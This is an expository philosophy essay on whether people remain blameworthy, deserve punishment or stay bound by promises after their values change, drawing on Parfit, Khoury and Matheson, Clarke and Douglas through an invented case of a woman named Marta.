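# Responsibility and promise-keeping after a person's values have changed

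## What it means for a person to persist while their values change

Over a lifetime, people change their minds about what is worth wanting and how they ought to treat others. Philosophers disagree about whether someone who now rejects the values she once acted on still deserves blame for what she did, still owes repair for it, or still has to keep promises she would never make today. Much of the modern debate starts from Derek Parfit (1942–2017), a British philosopher who suggested that we can describe one person's life as a series of successive selves, each strongly connected internally but only weakly connected to the others. A version of the problem also arises for AI models, because developers retrain and replace models that have already acted or made promises.

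In an invented case, Marta believes at 22 that private property is a fraud on the poor. That year she takes £3,000 from the safe of the shop where she works. She also promises her friend Tom that she will help him publish his radical newspaper for as long as he runs it. At 50 she owns a shop herself. She thinks stealing is wrong whoever owns the money, and that the newspaper, which Tom still runs, does more harm than good. Her views changed over those 28 years without pressure from anyone or the effects of illness.

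There are three separate questions about Marta at 50: whether she is the same person who opened the safe, whether she is blameworthy now for opening it, and whether she is bound now to give up her weekends to the newspaper. The second question concerns what philosophers call diachronic blameworthiness, as opposed to how blameworthy she was at the time. People often try to settle all three by saying "She's a different person now", and they take it to follow that she need not answer for the theft or keep the promise. Each of those steps needs an argument. Marta could be the very same person and deserve less blame than she did. She could also deserve no blame at all and still owe Tom his weekends, since making a promise usually involves no wrongdoing.

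### Two senses of "the same person"

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses billiard balls to distinguish two relations that are both called identity. Two white billiard balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly similar, but they are not numerically identical, meaning one and the same thing. If someone paints one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to the ball it was yesterday, but it is still numerically the same ball. Khoury and Matheson, in *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, identify two logical features of numerical identity. It does not come in degrees, and it is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C.

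When people say "She's not the same person she was at 22," they nearly always mean that her qualities have changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* gives the example of a woman called Baffles, who loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character. Someone who asks whether Baffles is still the person she was before assumes that Baffles existed before, and wants to know whether she is still the same sort of person. Likewise, if Marta has changed a great deal, she is the same woman who existed before the change.

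Parfit allows that, on some views, a large enough qualitative change ends numerical identity, so that the original person has ceased to exist and someone else is here, rather than the same person having become very different. Whether Marta's change could be of that kind depends on what makes someone numerically the same person over time.

On the biological criterion, a person now is identical with some later individual if and only if the two are biologically continuous, meaning that one organism's vital functions have continued from the first time to the second. No mental life has to survive, so someone in a permanent vegetative state would still exist on this view, as Khoury and Matheson point out. The psychological criterion requires the person's mental life to continue through an unbroken series of overlapping steps, with the right kind of cause and no rival who also inherits it. If surgeons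 moved your cerebrum into a body with an empty head, you would go with it on the psychological criterion but stay behind with your brain stem on the biological one. Most philosophers writing on the question since the early twentieth century favour some psychological view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, though a few deny that there are any informative conditions for persistence.

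Marta's organism has lived on without a break, and so has her mental life, even on the strictest version of the psychological criterion that Parfit considers. That version treats character as continuous through a radical change if the change came about in a normal way, meaning that the person set out to change, grew older, or responded naturally to what happened to her. Unwanted changes caused by direct tampering with the brain would break that continuity, but nobody tampered with Marta's brain. So on either criterion, the woman of 50 is the person who took the money.

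Philosophers dispute how much follows from this. Blame seems to require at least that the person blamed is the one who did the act. Khoury and Matheson imagine twins, one of whom robs a shop and kills its owner while the other goes to prison for it, and few would say that the innocent brother deserves the blame. Yet Eric Olson and David Shoemaker argue that numerical identity is irrelevant to moral responsibility, as Gurba (2023) reports in *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*. On their view, biological processes might make Marta the same individual, while her responsibility depends on psychological relations. Gurba disagrees, and holds that any account of our identity over time has ethical implications. Taking Marta's case further requires examining what psychological continuity consists of.

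### Connectedness and continuity

Parfit's account of persistence starts from direct psychological connections, such as the one between a memory and the experience remembered, or between an intention and the later act that carries it out. A belief, desire or character trait that lasts is also a direct connection. Psychological connectedness means that such connections hold. It comes in degrees, since there might be several thousand connections between a person today and a person yesterday, or just one.

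Parfit uses the term "strong connectedness" when there are enough direct psychological connections between a person at one time and at another. He doubts that anyone can define "enough" precisely, but he counts it as sufficient if the number of direct connections over any given day is at least half the number that hold over a day in nearly every actual life. A healthy adult easily meets this standard every day. Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness, so it can link two times that share no direct connection.

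Some made-up numbers show how strong connectedness can fail while continuity holds. Suppose that 100 direct connections hold over a day in nearly every actual life, which puts the threshold for strong connectedness at 50. Suppose also that 70 per cent of connections survive each decade, and that old and new features are lost at the same rate. After *t* years, 100 × 0.7^(*t*/10) connections remain. Marta at 32 has 70 connections to herself at 22, so the two are strongly connected. At 42 she has 49, having fallen below the threshold after about nineteen and a half years, and at 50 she has about 37. Yet she loses only about one connection in ten thousand from one day to the next, so every link in the chain is about as strong as it can be, and the chain runs all the way back to the night at the safe.

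Nobody can really count connections this way. Parfit concedes in an endnote that there are many ways to number them, and he thinks some should weigh more than others, especially distinctive ones, which differ from person to person. All English speakers remember how to speak English, so that memory does little to make Marta who she is. If distinctive connections do weigh more, losing her political convictions might weaken her tie to her younger self more than losing a thousand memories of everyday meals would.

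The gap between 70 and 49 also underlies an old puzzle about identity. Philosophers usually read John Locke as suggesting that memory makes a later person the same as an earlier one. In 1785, the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid objected with the example of a brave officer. As a boy, he was flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer, he captured an enemy standard and still remembered the flogging. As an old general, he remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. If memory settles identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy, which is impossible because identity is transitive.

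Strong connectedness has the same problem. If identity consisted in strong connectedness, Marta at 42 would be the same person as Marta at 32, who would be the same person as Marta at 22, but Marta at 42 would not be the same person as Marta at 22. Parfit uses himself as an example. He is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and so on back from each day to the one before, but he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, even though he is the same person. Setting a threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or a no, but it does not make the relation transitive. Being linked by a chain of strong connections is transitive, because a chain from boy to officer, joined to a chain from officer to general, is a chain from boy to general, and this is why the psychological criterion appeals to continuity.

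Khoury and Matheson argue that this repair has a drawback, because continuity does not guarantee that any distinctive feature of a person survives. You are psychologically continuous with yourself at two, though you probably remember nothing from that age and share none of that child's projects. So Marta could have lost every conviction she held at 22 and still be the same person. To find out whether anything of the young thief is left in her, we have to ask about connectedness.

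Parfit argues that direct psychological connections matter as well as continuity, and he declines to rank the two. Suppose you learn that two days from now you will remember only what happens to you tomorrow. Your memory would still be continuous, since each day links to the next, but most people would think they were about to lose something they valued highly. Similarly, a person could stop loving everyone she now loves without any break in continuity. Parfit's argument is about what we have reason to care about in our own survival, so it takes a further argument to show what Marta deserves or owes.

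### What counts as a change of values

A change of values here means a change in what someone believes is worth wanting or right to do. A person can lose a desire without changing their values. From the age of 7 until he was 24, Parfit wanted more than anything to be a poet. He later lost that desire, but he did not come to think poetry less worthwhile. By contrast, a young man in an example Parfit takes from Thomas Nagel expects his values themselves to change. He now prizes spontaneity, risk and strong emotion, but expects that in twenty years he will prize security, status and wealth. He may find those future values contemptible, and he can't treat the coming change as a mere shift of taste unless he stops regarding his present ideals as ideals.

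Several other kinds of change can look like a change of values from outside.

Losing memories is different from changing values. Marta might forget the theft and still think shopkeepers deserve it, or she might remember every detail with horror. Parfit says he would rather suffer amnesia than have surgery that gave him a quite different and obnoxious character, which suggests that character can matter more to us than memory.

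Clouded judgment is different from a change in values. In an earlier essay, *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit imagines asking a friend to promise never to give him a cigarette, even if he begs for one. The friend can later refuse him because addiction clouds his judgment, without supposing that he has become a new person. Odysseus, tied to the mast as he sailed past the Sirens, is the classical case. Marta's rejection of the newspaper is different because she would repeat it after a good night's sleep.

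New information can also change a person's decision without changing their values. A man who learns that his wine contains poison puts the glass down, but his taste in wine hasn't changed. If Marta had found out at 25 that Tom was pocketing the subscriptions, she might have quit the newspaper because of the same ideals that made her join. A change in circumstances is a third possibility. For example, she might fall ill, or Tom might inherit a fortune and no longer need help.

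A rough test is whether Marta at 22, if she were thinking clearly and knew all the facts that Marta at 50 knows, including how things have turned out, would agree with her older self. If she would, what changed was her information or circumstances. If she would still object, her values have changed. The test is harder to apply in real life, where the same experience can change both knowledge and values. Twenty years of working in a shop teach a person what theft does to a small business and also alter what she cares about, and she may be unable to tell the two changes apart.

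A person's values can change for the better or for the worse, and the person who has changed is badly placed to judge which. Parfit observes that ideals often fade and judgment often declines; many poets, he says, make worse and worse selections from their own work. But nobody can hold a value while thinking it mistaken. If I were convinced that a view I will hold later is better justified than my present one, I would in effect have changed my mind already. Marta's approval of her present values is therefore weak evidence that she has reformed, since at 22 she also approved of the values she had then.

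### The vocabulary of promising

The person who makes a promise, here Marta, is the promisor, and the person she makes it to, here Tom, is the promisee. Owens (2016), in *Promises and Conflicting Obligations*, assumes that to promise is to communicate an intention to undertake an obligation by that very act. Marta has a duty to help with the newspaper only because she chose to take it on, and she owes it to Tom alone. This makes it unlike most moral duties, such as her duty not to steal, which she owes to everybody and never agreed to.

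The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), held that a promise gives the promisee temporary authority over the promisor's will in some specific matter. Philosophers disagree about where that authority comes from. Joseph Raz bases it on the value of being able to commit ourselves to others, which makes cooperation and relationships of trust possible. David Hume thought that promises would not even be intelligible without a human convention of promising.

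Authority of this kind includes the power to give it up. Release is the promisee's act of freeing the promisor from the promise. Parfit reports the common belief that a promisee of sound mind can always do this, whatever the promise was about. A private decision needs no release. If Marta had only resolved at 22 to work on the newspaper, she could drop the resolution at 50 without answering to anyone. But she promised Tom, so she can tell him she no longer believes in the newspaper and ask him to release her. If he refuses, any argument that she is free must rest on something other than release.

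## Parfit's argument that a changed person deserves less punishment

Tom can release Marta from her promise, but no one has a similar power over her theft of the £3,000. If she deserves less punishment for the theft at 50 than she did at 22, the reason must be something that happened to her in between. In his 1973 essay, Parfit argued that weakened psychological connections could be such a reason. He thought the strength of this reason depends on what a person's identity over time involves.

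### The Simple and Complex Views

On what Parfit calls the Simple View, personal identity is a further fact beyond the continuity of a person's body and mind, and it holds either completely or not at all. Someone who believes in a soul that stays the same through every change of conviction takes this view. On the Complex View, identity over time consists only in bodily and psychological continuity. Parfit regards bodily continuity as morally trivial, so on this view only psychological continuity bears on what people deserve.

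People on both sides can agree that Marta either is or is not the thief. Parfit compares identity to kinship. We can call a daughter and a remote cousin equally relatives, although the daughter is much closer kin. Similarly, he argues, identity is all-or-nothing in its logic, but what it involves has degrees. On the Complex View, then, Marta at 50 is simply the same person as the thief, even though much of what makes her so has worn away.

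The same is true of nations. The Norman Conquest weakened the continuity of England's people and political system, and it may be unclear whether the same nation survived. But once we know how far the people and the political system changed, there is nothing left to find out. Parfit (1982) credits the comparison with nations to David Hume, and a similar one with ships to Thomas Hobbes. In the 1973 essay he uses the comparison with nations as a rough test of what people believe. Anyone who accepts that a person survives in the way nations do takes the Complex View, and anyone who resists, as he suspects most of us do, takes the Simple View.

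Parfit thinks we are wrong to believe that identity is a further fact, beyond physical and psychological continuity, and a note to the essay sketches why. It describes a long range of possible operations. In the first, surgeons replace none of your cells. In each later one, they replace a few more with slightly less accurate duplicates, until the last operation produces someone quite unlike you. You would survive the first operation but not the last. If identity were a further fact, there would have to be an exact point in the range where you suddenly stopped surviving, and Parfit finds this unbelievable.

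On the Complex View, we can divide a life into successive selves, much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon England, medieval England and so on. After a marked change of character or conviction, someone might say, "It was not I who did that, but an earlier self." Parfit warns that these selves are not a new kind of thing, and that asking when one ended is like asking what marked the end of the Middle Ages. He also distinguishes a descriptive use of the phrase, which implies only that the connections are weak, from an evaluative use, which gives that weakness moral significance. His argument about desert must rely on the descriptive use, because a convict who already means "so I don't deserve this" when he talks of his past self has assumed what he needs to show.

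Parfit points out in *Reasons and Persons* that talk of past selves has limits. It suits sharp breaks, but where connections fade smoothly, as Marta's did, we have to talk about degrees of connectedness instead. People can also abuse the idea. If a man who robbed a bank this morning blames a past self, others can fairly answer that it was him.

### The argument about desert

With one unstated premise filled in, the argument runs as follows:

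1. The Complex View is true, so a person's identity over time involves nothing beyond bodily and psychological continuity.
2. Psychological connectedness has degrees, and a convict may be only weakly connected to himself at the time of his crime.
3. What the convict deserves now depends on how he is now related to himself at the time of the crime.
4. When a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, we can more plausibly claim that it has less importance and, in extreme cases, none.
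5. So it becomes more plausible to claim that a weakly connected convict deserves less punishment, and perhaps none if the connections are very weak.

Parfit does not defend the premise about degrees, but he says that most of us already rely on it. For example, we may think that we have special duties to help our close relatives, weaker ones to help more distant relatives, and no special duties to the most distant.

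Parfit's conclusion extends the idea of diminished responsibility without appealing to mental illness. He argues that the punishment the convict deserves depends on how closely he is connected to the criminal he was, just as the punishment a sane accomplice deserves depends on how complicit he was in the crime. Parfit gives no formula, but suppose desert were strictly proportional to connection. In the invented example, Marta at 50 has about 37 of the original 100 connections. If her theft merited two years in prison at the time, it would now merit about nine months, while a murder that merited thirty years would still merit about eleven.

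If connections generally weaken with time, the argument also supports statutes of limitations, which bar prosecution after a fixed period. Parfit grants that these statutes have other justifications, and that the weakening is only a general tendency, since an old man can be closer to himself as a child than to himself as a youth. In *Reasons and Persons* he adds that the statutes may exempt very serious crimes, as his claim would lead us to expect. This is because a proportional reduction that leaves a few months for a theft would still leave a long sentence for a murder.

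Even if a convict deserves less punishment because he has changed, there may be as much reason to detain him. Whether he needs reforming or is too dangerous to release depends on what he is like now, not on how he is related to his past self who committed the crime, so Parfit treats these two grounds for detention as unaffected. Deterrence, he says, depends on whether people contemplating a crime care about their later selves. If they do, detaining those later selves could still deter them. But Marta, at 22, might not have cared about being in prison at 50, in which case the prospect would not have deterred her.

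In practice, reform, public safety and deterrence may justify little punishment for old crimes. Douglas (2019), in *Punishing Wrongs from the Distant Past*, points out that few people who offended decades ago still have the disposition and ability to reoffend. Punishing old crimes probably adds little deterrence, because few offenders escape for decades and are then caught, and people tend to discount harms in the distant future. Plausibly, no punishment should exceed what the offender's culpability warrants, whatever its purpose. If culpability declines as psychological connectedness weakens, the maximum justified punishment declines too, so Parfit's argument matters even to people who reject retribution.

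Parfit claims only that the Complex View supports his conclusion, meaning that it makes the conclusion more plausible and helps to explain it. The conclusion is more plausible than it would be if the Simple View were true, but that does not make it more plausible than its denial. The Complex View does not entail the conclusion either. Parfit says that even if we cannot make sense of the idea that we deserve punishment for all our parents' crimes, it would still make sense to think that we deserve it for the crimes of our earlier selves, because two relations can be similar in form but differ in moral importance. Someone could therefore accept the Complex View and still think that Marta deserves as much punishment as ever.

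### What *Reasons and Persons* adds

By 1984 Parfit was calling much the same two views Non-Reductionist and Reductionist. He now said outright that a convict deserves less punishment if he is less closely connected to the person he was when he committed the crime, and he thought this more plausible than its denial.

Parfit also considers what he calls the Extreme Claim. Some people argue that if identity involves no deep further fact, nobody ever deserves punishment for a past crime. Thomas Reid called identity "the foundation of all rights and obligations, and of all accountableness." His contemporary Joseph Butler thought that, on a view like Locke's, we would deceive ourselves by charging our present selves with anything we had done. The Extreme Claim applies however little someone has changed, so Marta would not deserve punishment even the morning after the theft, when nearly all her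 connections to the thief were intact.

Parfit imagines a criminal who divides into two people, Lefty and Righty, who both have his memories and character. Suppose a further fact, beyond psychological continuity, makes Righty the criminal. One can then defensibly say that Lefty deserves no punishment, because he didn't commit the crime and didn't exist when it happened. Now suppose someone who thinks this comes to believe that there are no further facts. He can still hold that desert requires one and conclude that nobody deserves anything, or he can decide that psychological continuity was enough all along. Parfit compares this to the dispute over whether we can deserve punishment if our acts were causally inevitable. He thinks both answers about identity are defensible, and he has found no argument that settles the matter.

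Parfit illustrates the claim about weak connections with an example. A ninety-year-old man who deservedly won the Nobel Peace Prize confesses that he hurt a policeman in a drunken fight when he was twenty. Parfit grants that this was a serious crime but thinks the man may not now deserve punishment.

Many readers will agree with Parfit about the old man, but perhaps for another reason. Allen Buchanan, whom Douglas cites, noticed that we may be giving the man credit for good works that have partly made up for the injury. To see whether weak psychological connections matter by themselves, we need a case without the good works. Douglas imagines an enthusiastic participant in Nazi mass killings who is now old but healthy, feels no remorse and has never tried to make amends. It isn't clear to Douglas that this man deserves a lighter sentence, even if he has few psychological connections to his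 younger self. I think most people would say outright that he does not.

In his later work *On What Matters*, Parfit held that nobody can deserve to suffer (Šataitis 2025, *D. Parfito reduktyvizmo iššūkiai baudžiamosios teisės teorijoms*). According to *Parfit on Free Will, Desert, and the Fairness of Punishment*, he rejected desert because he rejected responsibility based on free will. He had already suggested in a note to the 1973 essay that a change of view about what causes our decisions would threaten desert more than a change of view about identity. On his later view, Marta does not deserve to suffer at either 22 or 50.

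### Identity, continuity or connectedness

The natural objection is that the crime was just as much Marta's, however much she has changed. Parfit accepts this but thinks it trivial on the Reductionist View, like the remark that every accomplice is just as much an accomplice. His reply would be a good one if the objection relied on a further fact, but the objection need not do so. Someone who holds the Complex View can think that Marta deserves punishment because she opened the safe, a fact about the past that does not change with time, any more than her date of birth does. This person would reject the premise that desert depends on how Marta is now related to the thief, beyond being the same person.

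Khoury and Matheson give one reason to doubt that identity alone is enough for blameworthiness. They argue that blameworthiness would then have nothing to do with the distinctive features of the person we are blaming. Parfit's case of division suggests that identity isn't necessary either. On the Reductionist View, neither of the resulting people, Lefty and Righty, is the original criminal, so if desert required identity, a murderer could wipe out his guilt by dividing, which is hard to believe. But the case doesn't favour connectedness over continuity, since Lefty and Righty have both in full. In ordinary lives, connectedness can weaken while continuity remains. Marta's continuity with the thief is unbroken, so if desert depends on continuity, she deserves as much punishment as she ever did.

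The premise about degrees doesn't settle this, because it has exceptions. Political understanding comes in degrees, but less informed adults still get a full vote. Culpability might work similarly, and Douglas mentions that it might start to fall only once connectedness drops below some threshold. When Parfit applies a similar principle to our concern for our own future, he concedes that a general claim cannot refute an alleged exception. If every marble so far has been white and the next one is black, we can't insist that it must be white because every marble is white. Parfit does list being responsible for something among the relations that we can rationally think less important when they hold to a lesser degree. But that shows only that his view of Marta is reasonable, and her critics' view may be too.

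In *Parfit, the Reductionist View, and Moral Commitment*, Palmer largely accepts Parfit's account of identity but, following Christine Korsgaard, argues that we may still have practical reasons to regard ourselves as the same person throughout our lives. His main evidence is that promises would be useless if they weakened whenever the promisor changed. This argument applies poorly to desert, because people make promises partly so that the commitment will outlast a change of mind, a purpose that theft does not have.

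### Whether the later self is an accomplice

The comparison with an accomplice has a more obvious weakness. Accomplices choose to take part, but Marta's later self, at 50, did not yet exist at the time of the theft and so could not have chosen to help. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser made this objection in 1990, and Douglas develops a version of it. The best reasons he can find for calling a later self an accomplice are that she benefits from the crime or still shares the attitudes behind it. But if a father steals, and his grown-up daughter lives partly on the proceeds and respects property as little as he did, we wouldn't think her culpable enough to punish.

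Šataitis offers two replies. One is that later selves control the consequences of a crime even though they had no control over the act. Marta could have paid the money back at any time. The other comes from Bernard Williams, who warned against thinking of later selves as literally other people. To the extent that Marta is connected to the thief, the theft is her own act. Parfit agrees that the convict and the criminal are the same person, so this is probably the better reading of him, but on this reading the comparison with an accomplice adds little. Responsibility extends beyond a person's own acts to complicity and indirect responsibility, as *Time Slice Agency and Moral Responsibility* (2015) points out. But an accomplice's share depends on what he did, and a man who lent the getaway car does not become less of an accomplice each year. The comparison shows that sane people can deserve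 different degrees of punishment, but not that what one person deserves shrinks over time.

Douglas proposes punishing the offender's later failures to make up for the crime. Suppose a man commits a crime at 20 and his duty to make up for it lasts twenty years. If he ignores it, then by 40 he no longer has that duty, but he has wronged his victim for two decades and now has a duty to make up for that. Ignoring this second duty is a further wrong, and so on into old age. At 80 he may deserve nothing for the original crime and still deserve punishment for his recent failures. Douglas admits that this seems to punish the man for the wrong thing, and he suggests treating the crime and the failures as parts of one long offence. On this account Marta could still deserve some punishment if she has kept quiet and kept the money. It would give no reason to punish someone who had confessed and repaid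 the money at 23.

### Locke on forgotten crimes

John Locke thought that we deserve no punishment for crimes we have forgotten. He argued that punishing a man for something he cannot be conscious of having done would be no different from creating him to be miserable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* discusses this argument and Locke's expectation that, on the Day of Judgment, people will not have to answer for what they know nothing about.

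Locke's view that people aren't responsible for crimes they can't remember has some merit. A man who remembers nothing may experience his sentence as a misfortune rather than as a response to what he did. But we can show him the evidence, and his bewilderment doesn't prove that he deserves to go free. The philosopher Peter Geach called Locke's view "morally repugnant." If a murderer hits his head while escaping and forgets the killing, Locke's test would excuse him even if he is as cruel as before. Parfit agrees that memory loss alone doesn't seem enough to excuse someone. He thinks changes of character are more relevant, though on most accounts of desert we would also need to know how the person changed and why.

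Connectedness improves on Locke's test by counting character as well as memory, but how much punishment a changed person deserves depends heavily on how we count connections. As Douglas notes, Parfit is usually read as saying that any significant loss of connections reduces culpability. An alternative is that only some losses do, such as when a person rejects the motives that led to the crime. These readings give different answers in a case from *Does Division Multiply Desert?*, where a man who committed murder a week ago has since thought hard about what he did and truly become virtuous. He has kept almost all his memories, skills and attachments, so if every connection counts, he deserves nearly as much punishment as he did last week. If only the traits behind the murder count, he no longer deserves punishment. Many people believe that he still ought to be punished, on the principle that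 those who culpably do very wrong acts deserve it, other things being equal. Showing that they are mistaken would require an argument that reform itself reduces blame, however little else about the person has changed.

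## Whether blameworthiness fades when the wrongdoer changes

A person can stop deserving punishment and still deserve blame. If Marta had served a prison sentence for the theft, no court could fairly send her back, but the shop's owner might still resent what she did. So Parfit could be right about punishment and leave the question of blame open. In *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2012), Andrew Khoury distinguished an agent's synchronic blameworthiness, which is how blameworthy she is for an act when she does it, from her diachronic blameworthiness, which is how blameworthy she is for it later. The two may differ. Khoury argued that whether responsibility lasts depends on psychological connectedness, though he thought most theorists assumed that it lasts as long as the person does.

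Blame in this debate is an attitude, such as resentment or indignation, that a person may never express. It is fitting if it represents its object accurately. Matheson (2024) compares blame to fear in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*. If a bear with sharp claws is coming towards you, your fear is fitting because the bear is dangerous, even if you would do better to stay calm so that it doesn't notice you. If the bear later loses its claws and teeth, your fear is no longer fitting.

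Blame can be accurate even when it does no good, and philosophers who disagree about whether blameworthiness fades are disagreeing about whether blame remains accurate. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes Moritz Schlick's 1930 view that asking who is responsible means asking where punishment or reward would supply a useful motive. On that view, there would be little reason to blame Marta at 50 for the sake of her own future conduct, since she has no wish to steal.

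### Two ways of being blameworthy forever

Khoury and Matheson attack a thesis they call "Blameworthiness is Forever", or BIF. According to BIF, if someone is blameworthy to a certain degree for an act when she does it, then anyone at a later time who is personally identical to her is blameworthy for it to the same degree. If Marta deserved blame of 4 out of 10 on the night she opened the safe, she still deserves 4 out of 10 at age 50 and will at age 90. Under BIF, personal identity is enough for an agent to remain blameworthy, but to become blameworthy she must first do something wrong with enough control and understanding.

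Because the past is fixed, it will always be true that Marta was blameworthy at 22. Khoury and Matheson don't dispute this, but it doesn't follow that she will always be blameworthy, just as a champion who was a fast swimmer at 20 may be a slow one at 80. Khoury and Matheson suspect that BIF is appealing partly because people confuse it with the trivial truth about the past, and they think Michael Zimmerman made this mistake in 1988. He began with the claim that if someone decides on something, it is true forever after that he decided on it. He concluded that if the person is culpable for the decision, he is culpable for it forever after.

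Matheson uses "terminability" for the view that blameworthiness for an act can diminish after the act, and "interminability" for its denial. Interminability is a very strong claim because it says that even the smallest drop is conceptually impossible for any act. One possible case in which blameworthiness falls from 10 to 9 would refute it. Saying that Marta's blameworthiness has faded does not excuse her, because an excuse would mean that she was never blameworthy.

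### Brian and Leon

Khoury and Matheson base their argument against BIF on the claim that neither biological nor psychological continuity guarantees that anything distinctive in a person's mind survives. If they are right, BIF implies that someone could be fully to blame for an act even though nothing that led her to do it remains in her. They use two cases to show how hard this is to accept.

Brian does something blameworthy and later severely damages his brain in a car accident. He is still biologically and psychologically continuous with the man he was, but he has lost the capacities that make someone a moral agent. The view that blameworthiness is forever (BIF) implies he is still just as blameworthy. Khoury and Matheson think this is confused, because only a moral agent can be blameworthy.

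Randolph Clarke, in *Still Guilty* (2022), replies that this principle could mean two things. It could mean that people are blameworthy only for what they did as moral agents, in which case it doesn't clear Brian, who was a moral agent when he acted. Or it could mean that people are blameworthy only while they remain moral agents. That would clear Brian, but Clarke says Khoury and Matheson give no argument for it. It would also clear everyone who has died, assuming that death is annihilation. Clarke grants that blaming Brian may be pointless, but this doesn't show that the blame would be inaccurate.

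At 30, Leon is a ruthless conquistador searching for a drink that confers immortality. He reaches an island where people often live beyond 500, perhaps because of the water from an ancient well. He drinks from the well and massacres the islanders. Over the next five centuries his character changes many times, at an ordinary pace, and at 530 his mind is exactly like a moral saint's. He has none of the conquistador's distinctive beliefs, desires or intentions, and he doesn't remember the massacre. Both his life and his mental life have continued without a break, so he is still Leon on both leading criteria of identity.

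Khoury and Matheson conclude that Leon at 530 is not blameworthy for the massacre. They argue that blaming someone partly means representing him as having a flaw, so blame fits only if he has that flaw, and a saint doesn't. Clarke replies that having committed mass murder is a large flaw, which Leon still has however oblivious he has become. They disagree about what a flaw is. Khoury and Matheson treat it as a feature of someone's present psychology, such as cruelty, which he can lose. But if having done the deed is itself a flaw, as Clarke suggests, nobody can ever lose it. Leon's case can't settle this, because how people react to him probably depends on which idea of a flaw they already hold.

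One could try to defend BIF by denying that the saint is Leon. Khoury and Matheson ask when, in that case, Leon ceased to exist. Suppose he changed by losing one psychological connection at a time. If he ceased to exist at an exact point, then he was fully blameworthy just before he lost a single connection, and the man who replaced him was not blameworthy at all. It is hard to see how such a small loss could matter so much. If Leon's identity faded gradually instead, it was not numerical identity, which has no degrees.

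Khoury and Matheson also have to explain why it seems right for Leon's victims to blame him. Suppose one islander survived the massacre and meets him 500 years later. Khoury and Matheson allow that her blame may be appropriate, but only in the sense that her evidence supports it. They compare her to a friend who has overwhelming but misleading evidence that you spread a vicious rumour about her. The friend's blame is reasonable but mistaken, and it may give you a reason to explain yourself and express regret. The comparison is not close, because the friend is wrong about what you did, while the islander is right about what Leon did. If someone proved to her that he had become a saint, her evidence would no longer support blame, and Khoury and Matheson would have to call her continuing resentment a mistake. Many people will find this harder to accept than the claim that a saint can be blameworthy.

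Khoury and Matheson's account of Leon's own guilt is more convincing. In an example from Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Daniel Jacobson argued that guilt in such a case can be both admirable and irrational, because a good person who has caused something terrible will search for grounds to reproach himself. Similarly, if Leon learned that he was continuous with the conquistador, he might search his mind for some remnant of the man and feel guilty because he believed there must be one. His guilt would be admirable, but on their view it wouldn't make him blameworthy. They also think he could have a reason to apologise, or even a duty to compensate survivors, without being blameworthy.

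### A function of connectedness

In place of BIF, Khoury and Matheson propose that diachronic blameworthiness is a function of relevant psychological connectedness. Let *B* be how blameworthy someone was at the time of the act, and let *c* be the proportion of relevant connections that remain, from 0 to 1. Her current blameworthiness is *B* × *f*(*c*). If she has not changed in any relevant way, she is as blameworthy as she was at the time of the act, so *f*(1) = 1. If no relevant connections remain, she is not blameworthy at all, so *f*(0) = 0. For values of *c* between 0 and 1, her blameworthiness depends on the shape of *f*.

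Suppose an offender deserved blame of 8 out of 10 at the time and her connectedness is now 0.25. If *f* is linear, she now deserves 2. If *f* is the square of connectedness, she deserves 0.5. If *f* is a threshold function, she deserves 8 if 0.25 is above the threshold and 0 if it is below.

Khoury and Matheson do not specify how blameworthiness depends on connectedness, saying only that the two may not be directly proportional and that the decline need not be steady. Blameworthiness might fade over centuries, as Leon's does, or stay level for years and then drop suddenly after a moral epiphany. But a threshold function would fit badly with their other claims. They think that blameworthiness diminishes as connectedness does, whereas losing connections above a threshold would make no difference. A threshold would also mean that losing one connection could make a fully blameworthy person blameless,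 and they rejected a sharp end to Leon's identity because of this kind of jump.

They also leave open which connections are relevant, as Parfit's argument about desert did. Khoury has suggested that blameworthiness depends on whether the psychological elements involved in carrying out the act persist. Matheson has suggested that a person may also need to be able to fit the act into her life story. The choice greatly affects how much blame Marta deserves. In the invented figures, she has kept about 37 of her original 100 connections, so if all of them count equally and the function is linear, a theft that deserved 4 out of 10 now deserves about 1.5. If only the belief that property is a fraud counts, she deserves no blame, because she has given that belief up. But she may also have opened the safe because she felt that being right excused her from asking anyone's permission, and she may run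 her own shop at 50 in the same spirit. If so, she still has one of the traits that led to the theft, although her opinions have changed completely.

Clarke's most troubling example is a problem for the view that only the states behind the act matter. A serial rapist takes a pill, knowing that it will turn him into a serial murderer who is thoroughly committed to respecting other people's wishes about sex. He no longer has the attitudes behind the rapes, so on this view he would seem to escape responsibility for them. If all psychological connections to his earlier self count, he probably remains responsible, since he could keep most of his memories and habits. But then a murderer who becomes virtuous within a week also remains almost fully blameworthy. A better reply may be that the rapes came from a general contempt for other people, which the rapist still has after taking the pill. To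 make this reply work, Khoury and Matheson would need a principled way to decide how broadly to describe a flaw, and their sketch does not include one.

The pill is also a problem for their answer to the worry that wrongdoers could get off too lightly. They say that someone who has committed an atrocity cannot reduce his blameworthiness just by doing charity work, because only a change in his psychology can do that, and good works are only evidence of such a change. They add that people can't alter their beliefs, desires and concerns at will. This may be true of ordinary people, but someone with such a pill could alter his within a minute.

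### The case that guilt is permanent

Clarke defends interminability with a short argument that starts from guilt, in the sense of being guilty of something rather than feeling guilty:

1. If someone is guilty of a moral offence, she remains guilty of it forever.
2. If she is guilty of it, she is culpable for it.
3. If she is culpable for it, she is to blame for it, which is to say that she is worthy of blame.
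4. So once someone is blameworthy for an offence, she is always blameworthy for it, and it will always be the case that some possible instance of blame would be fitting.

Clarke supports the first premise by comparing moral guilt to criminal guilt. A convict who has completed her sentence or been pardoned may owe nothing more, but she is still guilty of her crime. Clarke is not saying that anyone deserves endless punishment, since a person can have a blaming attitude without imposing any sanction.

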